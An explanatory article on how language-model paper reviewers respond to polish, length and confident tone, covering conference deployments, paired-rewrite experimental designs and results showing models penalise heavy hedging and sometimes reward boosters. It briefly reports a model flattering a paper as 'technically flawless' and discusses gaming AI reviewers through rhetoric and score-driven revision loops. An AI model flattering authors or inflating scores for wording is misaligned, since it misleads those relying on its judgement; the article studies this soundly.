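# Sensitivity of language-model paper reviewers to polish, length and confident tone

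## What does a language-model reviewer do, and when is its response to writing an error?

In peer review, journals and conferences ask independent researchers to judge a paper before publication. At a machine-learning conference, the reviewer usually fills in a form with a summary, strengths and weaknesses, scores for particular qualities, and a rating used in deciding whether to accept the paper. A language-model reviewer is a language model that takes a paper and review instructions and returns the same kind of review. Conferences are interested in these reviewers because there are now too many submissions for the available human reviewers. AAAI, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received about 15,000 submissions for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026.

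The rating should depend on the research, but the model reads only the paper, and the same methods, data and results can be written up in many ways. Presentation here means everything about how a paper is written and laid out that can change while the research stays the same.

### From paper to score

A language-model reviewer works from the paper, a rubric (the qualities to judge and the scale to judge them on) and instructions for carrying out the review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used a simple version in which the model takes a PDF and returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and a rating.

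The file format determines which features of presentation can reach the model. Extracted text preserves vocabulary, tone and length but loses most of the layout. A PDF keeps the layout, since current models process both the text and images of the rendered pages. For AAAI's 2026 conference, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026) gave the model each paper as both a PDF and markdown, a text format that marks up headings, tables and formulas. They had found that the model misread equations and tables when given only the PDF.

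Rubrics differ in wording but overlap heavily. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) drew five criteria from the guidelines of major conferences and publishers (novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity and reproducibility) and added a sixth category for everything else. Many review forms ask for separate marks, or sub-scores, for soundness (whether the methods and evidence support the claims), contribution (how much the work adds) and clarity. The overall score is the reviewer's single rating of the whole paper, and forms do not usually set a formula for deriving it from the sub-scores. The scale for the overall score also varies. Li and colleagues had their models use whole numbers from 1 to 10 for papers from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. For papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), they allowed only 1,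 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so the smallest possible change in score is sometimes one point and sometimes two.

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) told GPT-5-mini to look for weaknesses as carefully as for strengths. They also gave it one reference paper for each rating level, on which all the human reviewers had agreed, and told it to award a rating only if the new paper matched or beat the reference at that level. The model still rated weak papers higher than people had, and its ratings shifted a good deal with the stance that the instructions prescribed. A score therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and changing the model can matter as much as changing the instructions. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research led by AI systems, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) gave three models identical instructions and a scale from 1 to 6, as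 reported in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. For the same papers, the average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The AAAI system is the most elaborate of these. It ran GPT-5 through five stages in order: the paper's story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the main contribution), its presentation, its evaluations, its correctness and its significance. The model could run code to check results and mathematics, and could search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft against the paper and revised it. Giving presentation its own stage seems meant to keep judgements of the writing separate from judgements of the science. The separation is only partial, because each stage also receives the output of all the earlier ones, so the model has its verdicts on the story and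 the prose when it checks the equations.

### Where such reviewers are in use

AAAI ran its pilot between August and November 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones, at a cost of less than a dollar a paper. The AI review gave no score or recommendation, so if a paper's writing swayed it, that could affect the decision only through the people who read the review. In a later survey, 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. In its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), AAAI told authors that they didn't need to do anything special about length or writing style beyond following the ordinary formatting rules, which is good advice only if the AI reviews don't reward such efforts.

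The pilot continues for the 2027 conference, but AAAI now shows the AI review to human reviewers only after they have submitted their own. The model's response to a paper's prose can therefore no longer influence a reviewer's first opinion, though it can still enter the discussion afterwards.

Agents4Science, held on 22 October 2025, went further and used model scores to decide which papers human experts would review. Three models rated all 253 complete submissions, and only the 79 papers with an average of 4.0 or more went on to the experts. A one-point rise from one model raises the average by a third of a point, which is enough to lift a paper from just below the cutoff to above it. Bianchi and colleagues also saw flattery, mostly from Gemini, which called one paper "technically flawless" where the human expert suspected unfinished experiments or selective reporting. It is impossible to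 tell from a single case whether the paper's wording had anything to do with the praise.

Automated research systems also use the reviewer's score to guide the next draft. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARIS that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight through repeated review and revision, running more than 20 experiments and removing unsupported claims. Some of that gain presumably reflects better research, but the system changed the experiments and the text together, so we can't tell from the final score how much each contributed. If the scoring model favors a certain kind of prose, repeated revision will push the draft toward it.

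Much of the use of language models in reviewing is private. Baumann and colleagues used labels from detection software, which marked 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 (21%) as AI-generated. Unlike AAAI's, these reviews came with ratings. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy of limited help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. This is only somewhat reassuring, because 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a survey admitted to using a model anyway. The difference between using a model and not using one could well be larger than the difference between the two policies.

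Most of the newest projects use a model to assist a human reviewer. NeurIPS is running a 2026 experiment that randomly assigns consenting reviewers, paper by paper, to work unassisted or with one of two forms of model help. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help but requires reviewers to disclose it and submit their own original assessment. On 26 October 2026, the publisher Springer Nature announced a joint project with Google DeepMind in *Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience* (2026). The Chinese news report *AI同行评审即将登场* (冯, 2026) describes a prototype, still in testing, that uses Google's Gemini models to help reviewers work through text, charts and images but leaves the judgement to them.

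Pressure to rely more on AI reviewers will probably grow. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. AI reviewers could still be sensitive to polished prose, because a review can be thorough and useful to the author while its score depends partly on how the paper is worded.

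### Polish and framing

"Writing" covers two rather different things here, and a short invented passage shows the difference. Suppose that some researchers have built a filter for training data and report it plainly:

> We made a filter that takes out examples with wrong labels before training. We tried it on three datasets, with three random seeds for each. On two of them the accuracy went up, by 1.2 and 0.8 points. On the other one it went down by 0.3 points. The filter may help when there are a lot of wrong labels.

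An editor tidies the prose:

> We developed a filter that removes mislabelled examples before training, and tested it on three datasets with three random seeds each. Accuracy rose by 1.2 and 0.8 points on two datasets and fell by 0.3 points on the third. The filter may help when mislabelling is common.

Someone with an eye on the acceptance rate then goes over it again:

> We introduce a novel filter that removes mislabelled examples before training, and validate it rigorously on three datasets with three random seeds each. Accuracy clearly improves, by 1.2 and 0.8 points on two datasets, with only a negligible dip of 0.3 points on the third. The filter is a general solution to mislabelled data.

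The editor changed only the polish, which covers vocabulary, grammar, sentence structure and, in a full paper, layout. The last rewrite changed the framing, which is how the paper presents the work's novelty, generality and support. It added boosters, words such as "clearly" and "rigorously" that strengthen the commitment to a claim, and dropped the hedge "may", which had weakened it. The numbers are the same in every version, but the last rewrite makes a stronger claim based on them. The filter is hardly a general solution, since it lowered accuracy on one of the three datasets.

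### When wording should not count

A reviewer can reasonably give the tidied passage a higher mark for clarity. Clarity is a virtue in a paper, and AAAI lists it among the things its reviewers score. But the reviewer makes an error if wording alone raises its mark for soundness, evidence or contribution, because rewording a result from three seeds doesn't add evidence.

A rewrite should change a paper's soundness mark only if it supplies information about the research. For example, a description may be so garbled that a reviewer cannot tell whether the authors kept their test data apart from their training data, and a rewrite may make this clear. If a patient reader could have learned the same facts from both versions, the mark should stay the same, apart from the variation that appears when a model is run twice on the same input.

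The overall score is harder to interpret because it may properly include some credit for clarity, so a modest rise after polishing could be that credit. Models may give clarity less weight than people do, however. Li and colleagues found that nearly all of their 12 models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than human reviewers did, with a gap of 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4. But this evidence covers only what the reviews discuss, and clarity can affect a score even if the review never mentions it. Sub-scores are the better guide where an experiment reports them.

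Before 2025, researchers who used language models to judge chatbot answers had already found that the models tended to favour longer answers and answers that sounded authoritative. The problem has since turned up in paper review as well. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) found that rewording the abstract alone raised models' scores for soundness, significance and contribution.

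Hedges are the difficult case because they can carry information. In the invented passage, "may" adds little, since the reader can see the mixed results and judge the filter by them. But suppose the authors had also watched the filter fail in some early trials that they left out of the paper. Then "may" is the only trace of those trials, and a reviewer who becomes more cautious on reading it has responded sensibly. Marking a hedged paper down is a mistake when the paper already reports the evidence behind the hedge and the reviewer treats the modest wording as a further defect.

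A similar defence of rewarding boosters, that confident authors may know something, is much weaker. Anyone can type "clearly", and when an experimenter has software add the word to compare two versions of a paper, it reflects no knowledge of the research. If anything, the assertive passage deserves a lower soundness score than the plain one, because its last sentence claims more than its numbers support. A change in framing should therefore sometimes lower the score rather than leave it unchanged, and in those cases a reviewer that raises the score makes an error larger than the rise itself.

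## How can an experiment change the writing and leave the science alone?

Comparing how assertive published papers are with the scores a model gives them would prove very little about whether the writing affects the model's judgment. The assertive papers probably would get higher scores, but researchers with strong results have good reason to write confidently, and careful researchers are often careful writers. A model that judged only the science would therefore still give the better-written papers higher scores.

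Length is also hard to separate from the science. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) studied 984 submissions to the shared reviewing system of the computational-linguistics conferences and found that the rejected papers were much shorter on average. Some papers are short because they report fewer experiments, which could explain both their length and their rejection, so the finding doesn't show that padding would have helped them.

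Comparing only papers that human reviewers rated alike does not fully adjust for quality, because human ratings are a poor measure of it and papers with equal ratings can still differ a good deal. Guo (2026) calculated in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* that across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two.

This kind of confusion may already have misled people about language models. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. When they compared long and short answers in existing datasets, length seemed to raise the scores markedly. When they changed the length of the same answers, the effect was much smaller. The length effect that earlier researchers reported may therefore have come partly from other differences between the long and short answers.

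### Two versions of one paper

The remedy is to compare each paper with itself. A simple model shows why this works:

> score = quality + b × presentation + noise

Quality is the score this reviewer would give the research itself. Presentation is a feature of the writing, such as assertiveness, and b is the number of points that each unit of it adds to the score. If the feature doesn't affect the score, b is zero. Noise is the variation in scores between repeated reviews of the same text.

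Subtract the scores of two different papers, and the result includes their difference in quality, which nobody can measure directly. Subtract the scores of two versions of one paper, counting the assertive version as 1 and the cautious one as 0, and quality drops out:

> assertive score − cautious score = b + difference in noise

Averaging the difference between versions over many papers reduces the noise and leaves b. Suppose b is zero but the assertive papers are one point better than the rest. Comparing different papers would show an effect of one point, while comparing versions of the same paper would show none. The model simplifies by treating b as the same for every paper. If wording matters more for some papers than for others, the average difference estimates the average effect.

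Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, used this paired design on 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote every paper twice, once with more boosters and fewer hedges, and once with fewer boosters and more hedges. A second pair of rewrites varied polish, imitating the academic English of native and non-native speakers without introducing mistakes. The researchers told the model not to change any claims, results, numbers, citations or technical terms, and to keep roughly the original length. The model saw one section at a time so it could not bring in material from elsewhere in the paper.

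Experimenters also have to check that the wording changed as intended. Here the assertive versions had 3.2 boosters and 0.8 hedges per thousand words, while the cautious versions had 0.7 boosters and 13.6 hedges. The originals had 1.9 boosters and 1.5 hedges, so the cautious rewrites changed the wording much more than the assertive ones did. If the two versions get different scores, most of the gap could therefore come from a penalty for heavy hedging rather than a reward for boldness.

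The reviewer then gets each version separately, without the authors' names and without being told that the text is a rewrite. A model that saw both versions side by side might notice what differed and allow for it. Both texts must go to the same release of the same model, with the same instructions. When Guo ran the same models twice on a sample of 24 papers, at most five papers switched between acceptance and rejection, but moving from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen cut the share of those papers on the accepting side by 71 percentage points. If a provider replaced its model halfway through an experiment, the change could easily hide any effect of the prose.

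### Why rewrite in both directions?

A simpler design compares the original paper with a single rewrite, as Baumann and colleagues did, but rewriting has effects of its own. A language model asked to make a paper more assertive will also fix typos, smooth transitions and make the prose sound more like a language model's, which may raise the score another language model gives it. If the assertive tone adds b points and these side effects add r, the rewrite beats the original by b + r, and the experiment can't separate the two. When Baumann and colleagues counted words, they found that their rewrites contained more emphatic words such as "robust" but also more hedges such as "may". If the experiment instead compares two rewrites, one more assertive and one less, both scores include r, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

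Reber and colleagues tested this idea in a case where they knew the right answer, because the first letter of a film review should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore made the harm from the typos look like an effect of the initial vowel. When the researchers had the rewrite changed again to begin with a vowel, that review's score stayed at −5.6, and across the dataset the estimated effect of the vowel was close to zero.

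The side effects cancel only if they are the same on average in both directions and add to the score without changing how much the feature under study affects it. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold, but they are much weaker than assuming that the rewriter has no side effects.

The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. In the confidence study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the original papers highest, the assertive rewrites second and the cautious rewrites lowest. Comparing only the originals with the assertive rewrites would have suggested that assertiveness lowers Gemini's scores. Both rewrites may have scored below the originals because their instructions called for removing all references to appendices, which a reviewer could well hold against a paper.

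### Did the content survive?

The experiment works only if every version of a paper reports the same research. With 504 papers and several rewrites of each, there are too many versions for people to read them all, so experimenters rely mostly on automatic checks.

Embedding similarity is the most common way to check that a rewrite has kept a paper's content. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Macharla Vasu and colleagues split both versions of each paper into passages, matched each passage to the closest one in the other version, and averaged the similarities. The averages ran from 0.997 to 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. These high scores are not strong evidence that the science stayed the same, because the cautious rewrites scored 0.998 with about nine times as many hedges as the originals.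 A measure that changes so little when hedges are added could also miss a dropped condition or an altered number.

Word overlap compares the words and word pairs in the two versions, giving more weight to distinctive ones. It is good at detecting lost technical terms but poor at detecting a missing "not", because that word is common and a small part of any paper. The overlap scores were above 0.99 for every kind of rewrite.

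A stricter check uses AlignScore, a model trained to estimate whether one text supports the statements in another. Running it in both directions checks for both invented and omitted claims. The cautious rewrites averaged 0.895, the lowest of the four kinds, but this rose to 0.935 when the researchers deleted hedges and boosters before comparing the texts. Part of the shortfall therefore came from the intended change in wording. The rest could come from AlignScore's errors or from real changes in the claims, and we can't tell which from the average.

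Sentences that the rewriter left unchanged also raise all these averages. Between 57% and 80% of the matched sentences were identical to the originals, depending on the kind of rewrite. A paper with hundreds of identical sentences and one badly distorted conclusion can still average close to 1.

Other experimenters lock parts of the paper. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, barred all edits to tables, equations, proofs and numerical results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, used software to compare the equations, citations, labels and code of each rewrite with the original. The software returned any violation to the rewriting model for repair and discarded versions that the model could not fix. The researchers deliberately left the prose, captions and discussion of results open to revision. Locking the evidence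 is sensible, but it doesn't stop a rewrite from changing the sentences that interpret the evidence. The assertive passage about the data filter in the previous section, for example, would pass such a check even though it overclaims.

Sometimes it is debatable whether even the intended edit changes only the writing. In *Surface or Substance?*, Al-Amodi (2026) removed numbers from some abstracts and added accurate ones to others. One edit replaced a balanced accuracy of 86.6% with "high balanced accuracy". Scores from GPT-4o-mini fell by about 2 points out of 100 when numbers were removed and rose by 1.6 when they were added. Al-Amodi treats these edits as changing only the surface, but a reader who sees "high balanced accuracy" can no longer learn the actual figure. Since the model was instructed to judge only what the abstract said, a slightly lower score seems reasonable.

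### Counting papers, points and decisions

To see how experimenters summarise the scores, suppose that a model reviews two versions of each of 100 papers, one more assertive than the other. The more assertive version scores one point higher for 30 papers, one point lower for 10, and the same for 60.

The preference ratio is the number of papers whose first version scores higher divided by the number whose second version does, here 30/10, or 3. The mean gain is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2 points. The sign test checks whether chance could explain the result. It ignores the ties and treats the other 40 papers as tosses of a fair coin, because either version would be equally likely to score higher if wording made no difference. On that assumption, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, is about 0.002.

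The ratio can mislead on its own. It would also be 3 if 75 papers scored higher in the assertive version, 25 scored higher in the cautious one and none tied, but the mean gain would then be 0.5. It would again be 3 if only four papers differed and split three to one, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.625). The sign test ignores the size of each change, so it counts a rise of one point and a rise of four points equally.

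Tied ratings can also mislead, because models use only a few of the ratings available to them. In Guo's study, twenty models rated papers from 1 to 4, and 473 of their 475 reviews gave a 2 or a 3. A reviewer may slightly prefer the assertive version of a paper and still give both versions the same rating. Guo also collected percentile estimates, which suggest that rounding can hide differences between papers. GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, but its percentile estimates did noticeably better.

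Because a conference decides on individual papers, even a mean gain of 0.2 can change decisions. A decision flip occurs when two versions of one paper fall on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4.5, the value Macharla Vasu and colleagues used, and that 12 of the 30 papers that gained went from 4 to 5, while 3 of the 10 that lost went from 5 to 4. Wording would then determine the outcome for 15 papers in 100, and nine more papers would be accepted in their assertive versions than in their cautious ones. If every paper had scored 7 or 8, the same mean gain would have flipped no decisions. A reviewer with few flips may therefore be no less sensitive to wording than one with many, and may simply give scores well above the threshold.

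### What happens when nothing changes

Some differences in score between two versions of a paper would appear even if the texts were identical. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each of their six models review each of ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of a single paper's scores, roughly their typical distance from that paper's average, was about 0.5 points for four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) found that 30 repeated reports on the same paper were nearly identical in wording but sometimes gave different scores.

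Noise of this size is tolerable in a large experiment. The difference between two reviews has a standard deviation √2 times that of one review, and averaging over n papers divides it by √n. With 504 papers, the mean difference has a standard error of about 0.03 points for a model with noise of 0.5, and about 0.08 for Gemini. For an author who gets one review, Gemini's noise could easily be larger than the effect of the wording.

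Noise also pulls the preference ratio toward 1, because it adds random wins to both sides. If the noise follows a bell curve and we ignore rounding, a true effect of half a point gives a ratio of about 3.2 when the noise is 0.5, but only 1.6 when it is 1.24. So two models could be equally sensitive to wording but have very different ratios. Noise affects flips just as much. When the versions differed in how native the English sounded, Gemini put the two versions on opposite sides of the threshold for 22% of papers, but the flips split almost evenly between the two directions. Only an imbalance between the directions is evidence of a bias.

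Averaging several reviews of each version would reduce noise, but it is expensive. Li, Wang and colleagues spent $29,166 on rewriting and reviewing, even though most versions got only one review from each model under each set of instructions. Al-Amodi averaged three scores per abstract but fixed the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Most of the repeated scores were identical, so averaging them removed little noise.

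When an experiment finds no effect, the reader needs to know whether it could have detected one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested this by telling the model reviewers to give weight to linguistic style. Four of the six models then showed a clear preference for native-sounding English. GLM 4.7 showed no preference even with this instruction, so the lack of one under normal instructions is weak evidence that it has none.

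Noise also causes regression to the mean. A paper that gets a very low first score is probably weaker than average, but it has probably been unlucky too. That bad luck doesn't carry over to the next review, so the score tends to rise even if the paper hasn't changed. High first scores tend to fall for the same reason. Suppose the average score is 5, and quality and noise contribute equally to the variation. An unchanged paper that first scores 3 should then get about 4 on a second reading.

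Anyone who rewrites only rejected papers and has them reviewed again will see some gain from regression to the mean, and may credit it to the rewriting. In the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, papers with low first scores tended to rise after rewriting and papers with high ones tended to fall. They acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain part of this, along with the limits of the scale, since a paper that scored 10 cannot score higher. Comparing the two opposite rewrites largely avoids the problem, because both come from the same original with the same first score and should regress by the same amount.

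### Can any rewrite leave the science alone?

The most serious objection to these experiments is that no rewrite preserves content perfectly. Hatzel and colleagues raise this objection to the full-paper rewriting by Baumann and colleagues, whose instructions did not restrict the model to cosmetic edits. Baumann and colleagues found that some rewrites added interpretations that the papers' experiments did not support. If a rewrite changes the reported research, a change in score may be justified.

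Rewriting in two directions controls for accidental changes to the content that both versions share, but not for changes that depend on the direction. A model asked to sound confident may drop "on two of the three datasets", while a model asked to sound cautious will probably keep it and may add a reservation of its own. The two versions then make different claims, and subtracting their scores doesn't remove the effect of that difference.

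Word-level ablations change one kind of word and leave the rest of the text alone, so they are less likely to alter the science. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used dictionaries and simple rules to insert or delete hedges and boosters in their existing rewrites. In one test they took the assertive versions and raised the number of hedges from 0.7 to 7.0 per thousand words, leaving the boosters almost unchanged. No language model edited the text at this stage, so none could have dropped a dataset or invented an interpretation. The added hedges alone lowered the scores from all three models tested, so accidental changes in content are unlikely to explain the whole effect of confident wording.

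Inserting "may" can still make a sentence clumsy, and a reviewer could be reacting to the clumsiness. It also weakens the claim, although a hedge that software adds by rule, like the boosters discussed earlier, is not based on any knowledge of the research.

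## Does confident wording raise review scores?

In an experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, all six models gave assertive versions of papers higher scores, on average, than cautious versions of the same papers. Three were commercial models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and three have weights anyone can download (Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7). The researchers chose models whose knowledge ended before 2026, so none could have learned which papers ICLR accepted.

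Each change in wording was small, but the changes added up over a whole paper. The researchers give examples from their own paper. Where the original has "flips predominantly favor" one version, the assertive rewrite has "flips clearly favor" and the cautious rewrite has "flips tend to favor". The shares below are percentages of the 504 papers, and the remaining papers in each comparison of scores were ties.

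| Reviewer | Assertive version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Preference ratio | Accepted only if assertive | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
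| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All of these preferences are statistically significant, though Gemini's only modestly so (p = 0.01). Sonnet has the highest ratio, but GLM has the largest average gap, at 0.78 points compared with 0.41 for Sonnet and 0.14 for GPT-5.5. GLM's scores are noisier, which pulls its ratio toward 1. Most individual differences were small, with 85% of pairs across all six models differing by one point or less.

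A small difference in score matters most for papers near the acceptance threshold. Sonnet's average score was close to the threshold of 4.5, and its decision differed between the assertive and cautious versions of nearly a quarter of the papers. Some of those differences are noise, since Sonnet's decision also changed for 16% of papers when the versions differed only in how native the English sounded. But the changes in that comparison split almost evenly between the two versions, whereas assertive wording got 18 more papers in every hundred accepted than cautious wording did. Gemma and Qwen hardly ever changed a decision because their scores averaged about 7 and 8, well above the threshold. If a conference ranked papers by Gemma's scores instead of applying a fixed threshold, wording could still change which papers got in.

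The exact review instructions seem to matter little, at least for Sonnet. On a subset of 126 papers, its preference ratio was 9.0 with the standard instructions, compared with 8.8 and 7.4 with two shorter sets.

### Which judgments changed?

Besides the overall score, each model rated soundness, significance, evidence and clarity from 1 to 4. All six tended to rate the assertive versions higher on soundness, significance and evidence, although neither version contained more evidence. Higher clarity marks would be easier to justify, because heavy hedging can make prose hard to follow, but only Sonnet, GLM and GPT-5.5 significantly favored the assertive versions on clarity, with ratios of 10, 5 and 2.1. The other three tended to rate the assertive versions as sounder without rating them significantly clearer.

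Assertive wording also changed the text of the reviews. The researchers used another model, Gemma 4, to label each remark as praise or criticism of one of 16 aspects of a paper, then subtracted the number of criticisms from the number of positive remarks. This balance improved most for presentation, by 0.29 remarks per review, but also improved for methodology, theory and contribution. Assertive wording could therefore influence readers even when reviews have no scores, as at AAAI. The more favorable remarks about presentation barely correlated with the change in score (0.04), so a better assessment of the prose probably doesn't explain the higher scores.

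A model can be a fairly good judge of papers in general and still give the same paper a lower score when its claims are hedged. Sonnet had the most lopsided preference for confident wording of the six models, yet its scores for the original papers were closer to the human average than a typical human reviewer's were. It could also tell good papers from bad to some extent. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

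### Native and non-native English

The models barely reacted to the other pair of rewrites, which imitated native and non-native academic English. In one example, the native version has "rests on two central properties" where the non-native version has "is based on two main properties". Preference ratios ran from 0.9 to 1.3, none significantly different from 1, and the average scores were nearly identical. Four of the six models gave the native versions somewhat higher marks for clarity, with ratios of 1.3 to 2.1, but about the same marks for soundness, significance and evidence, which is close to how a reviewer should treat polish.

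The finding applies only to fluent English, not to the mistakes that many second-language authors worry about. For fluent text, the models may be fairer than people. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from an earlier experiment that human reviewers rated abstracts lower when the same content was written in less native-sounding English.

Four of the reviewers could evidently tell the native and non-native versions apart, but mostly ignored the difference under ordinary instructions. When the instructions deliberately biased them toward style, GPT-5.5 favored the native versions by 6.8 to 1, Sonnet by 4.3 to 1, Gemma by 2.9 to 1 and Gemini by 2.2 to 1. Qwen's ratio of 1.7 was not significant, and GLM's was 1.0.

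Sonnet's preference for assertive over cautious versions unexpectedly fell from 9.0 to 4.0 under the biased instructions. If that preference were based on good style, an instruction to reward style should have strengthened it. The comparison is loose because the biased instructions also left out the review criteria and the sub-scores. Still, the result fits the evidence from the sub-scores that the models treat assertive wording as a sign of better science.

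The researchers then combined the two kinds of rewriting for 126 papers to compare the effects of polish and confidence. Sonnet gave the non-native but assertive version the higher score for 24% of papers and the native but cautious version for only 4%. Gemma (37% to 12%), Qwen (33% to 7%) and GLM (48% to 27%) also significantly favored the assertive version. GPT-5.5 and Gemini favored it too, but not significantly. With confidence held fixed, only one of twelve tests showed a significant preference for native wording. In that test, GPT-5.5 favored native wording among the assertive versions (p = 0.017). Twelve independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance nearly half the time, so this is weak evidence of a preference for native wording.

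### A reward for confidence or a penalty for hedging?

If a model scores an assertive version of a paper above a cautious one, it may be rewarding confidence or penalizing caution, and a test without a neutral version can't show which. For example, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test for models that judge answers to questions, in which every wrong answer is worded assertively and every right answer is worded uncertainly. A model that picks the wrong answer might do so for either reason.

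Macharla Vasu and colleagues also had all six models score the original papers. The cautious versions scored significantly below the originals with every model. The assertive versions scored higher than the originals with only two models, GPT-5.5 and Gemma, by 0.07 and 0.12 points. Sonnet and Gemini scored the originals higher than the assertive versions, and Qwen and GLM showed no significant difference between the two.

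This already suggests a penalty, but the side effects of rewriting may have lowered the assertive versions' scores and hidden a benefit from their tone. The native and non-native rewrites are a better baseline than the originals because they should share most of those side effects, including the lost references to appendices. They contain 2.3 and 1.5 hedges per thousand words, close to the originals' 1.5. The table gives average overall scores.

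| Reviewer | Original | Native | Non-native | Assertive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

The assertive versions score almost the same as this baseline, averaging within about a tenth of a point of the native and non-native versions for every model. The cautious versions lose about 0.1 points with GPT-5.5, 0.2 with Gemini, 0.3 with Sonnet and Qwen, 0.5 with Gemma and 0.8 with GLM. The comparison is rough, because the averages for the language rewrites are rounded to one decimal place and those rewrites changed more sentences than the assertive ones did, but rounding can't explain a pattern this uneven.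 Gemini's average fell by about half a point or more after every kind of rewriting, so the assertive versions' loss against the originals had little to do with assertiveness.

Most of the measured effect is therefore a penalty for heavy hedging. Removing hedges might still raise scores, but the originals had hardly any to remove. The cautious rewrites added about 12 hedges per thousand words, while the assertive ones removed 0.7. If each hedge lowered the score by the same amount, removing so few would recover only about 6% of what the cautious versions lost, or 0.03 points for Sonnet, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Machine-learning authors may already hedge so little that they get most of the benefit.

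Boosters are a fairer place to look for a reward, since the two rewrites moved them by similar amounts, up by 1.3 per thousand words and down by 1.2. The word-level edits tested them separately with GPT-5.5, Sonnet and Gemini:

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove boosters from assertive version | 14% up, 15% down | 14% up, 23% down | 28% up, 31% down |
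| Add hedges to assertive version | 7% up, 23% down | 6% up, 39% down | 26% up, 40% down |
| Add boosters to cautious version | 7% up, 21% down | 12% up, 23% down | 22% up, 37% down |

Removing boosters significantly lowered scores only with Sonnet, so Sonnet seems to score papers slightly higher for using them. The researchers did not run these edits with Gemma, the model that most clearly scored assertive versions above the originals.

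The last row is harder to explain. All three models lowered a cautious paper's score when boosters were added, though the score should have risen if boosters helped. One explanation is that a sentence both emphatic and hesitant, such as "this clearly may suggest", is bad writing. If so, clumsiness could also explain part of the drop in scores from inserted hedges. With GPT-5.5, about two extra boosters per thousand words lowered scores roughly as much as six extra hedges.

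The word-level edit raised hedging to 7.0 per thousand words, about half the 13.6 in the full cautious rewrites, yet Sonnet's preference was almost identical in the two comparisons (39% to 6%, and 40% to 6%). Either the penalty reaches its full size well before 13.6 hedges per thousand words, or the mechanical insertions hurt in ways that fluent hedging would not. We can't tell which from these results. Opus 5 wrote the full rewrites as continuous prose, so they avoid the problem of mechanical insertion, and they show a penalty with all six models.

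Experiments with other models and materials mostly find that cautious wording lowers scores more than confident wording raises them. When Li, Wang and colleagues varied how boldly papers claimed novelty, the bolder versions scored an average of 0.19 points higher than the originals, and the cautious versions scored 0.35 points lower.

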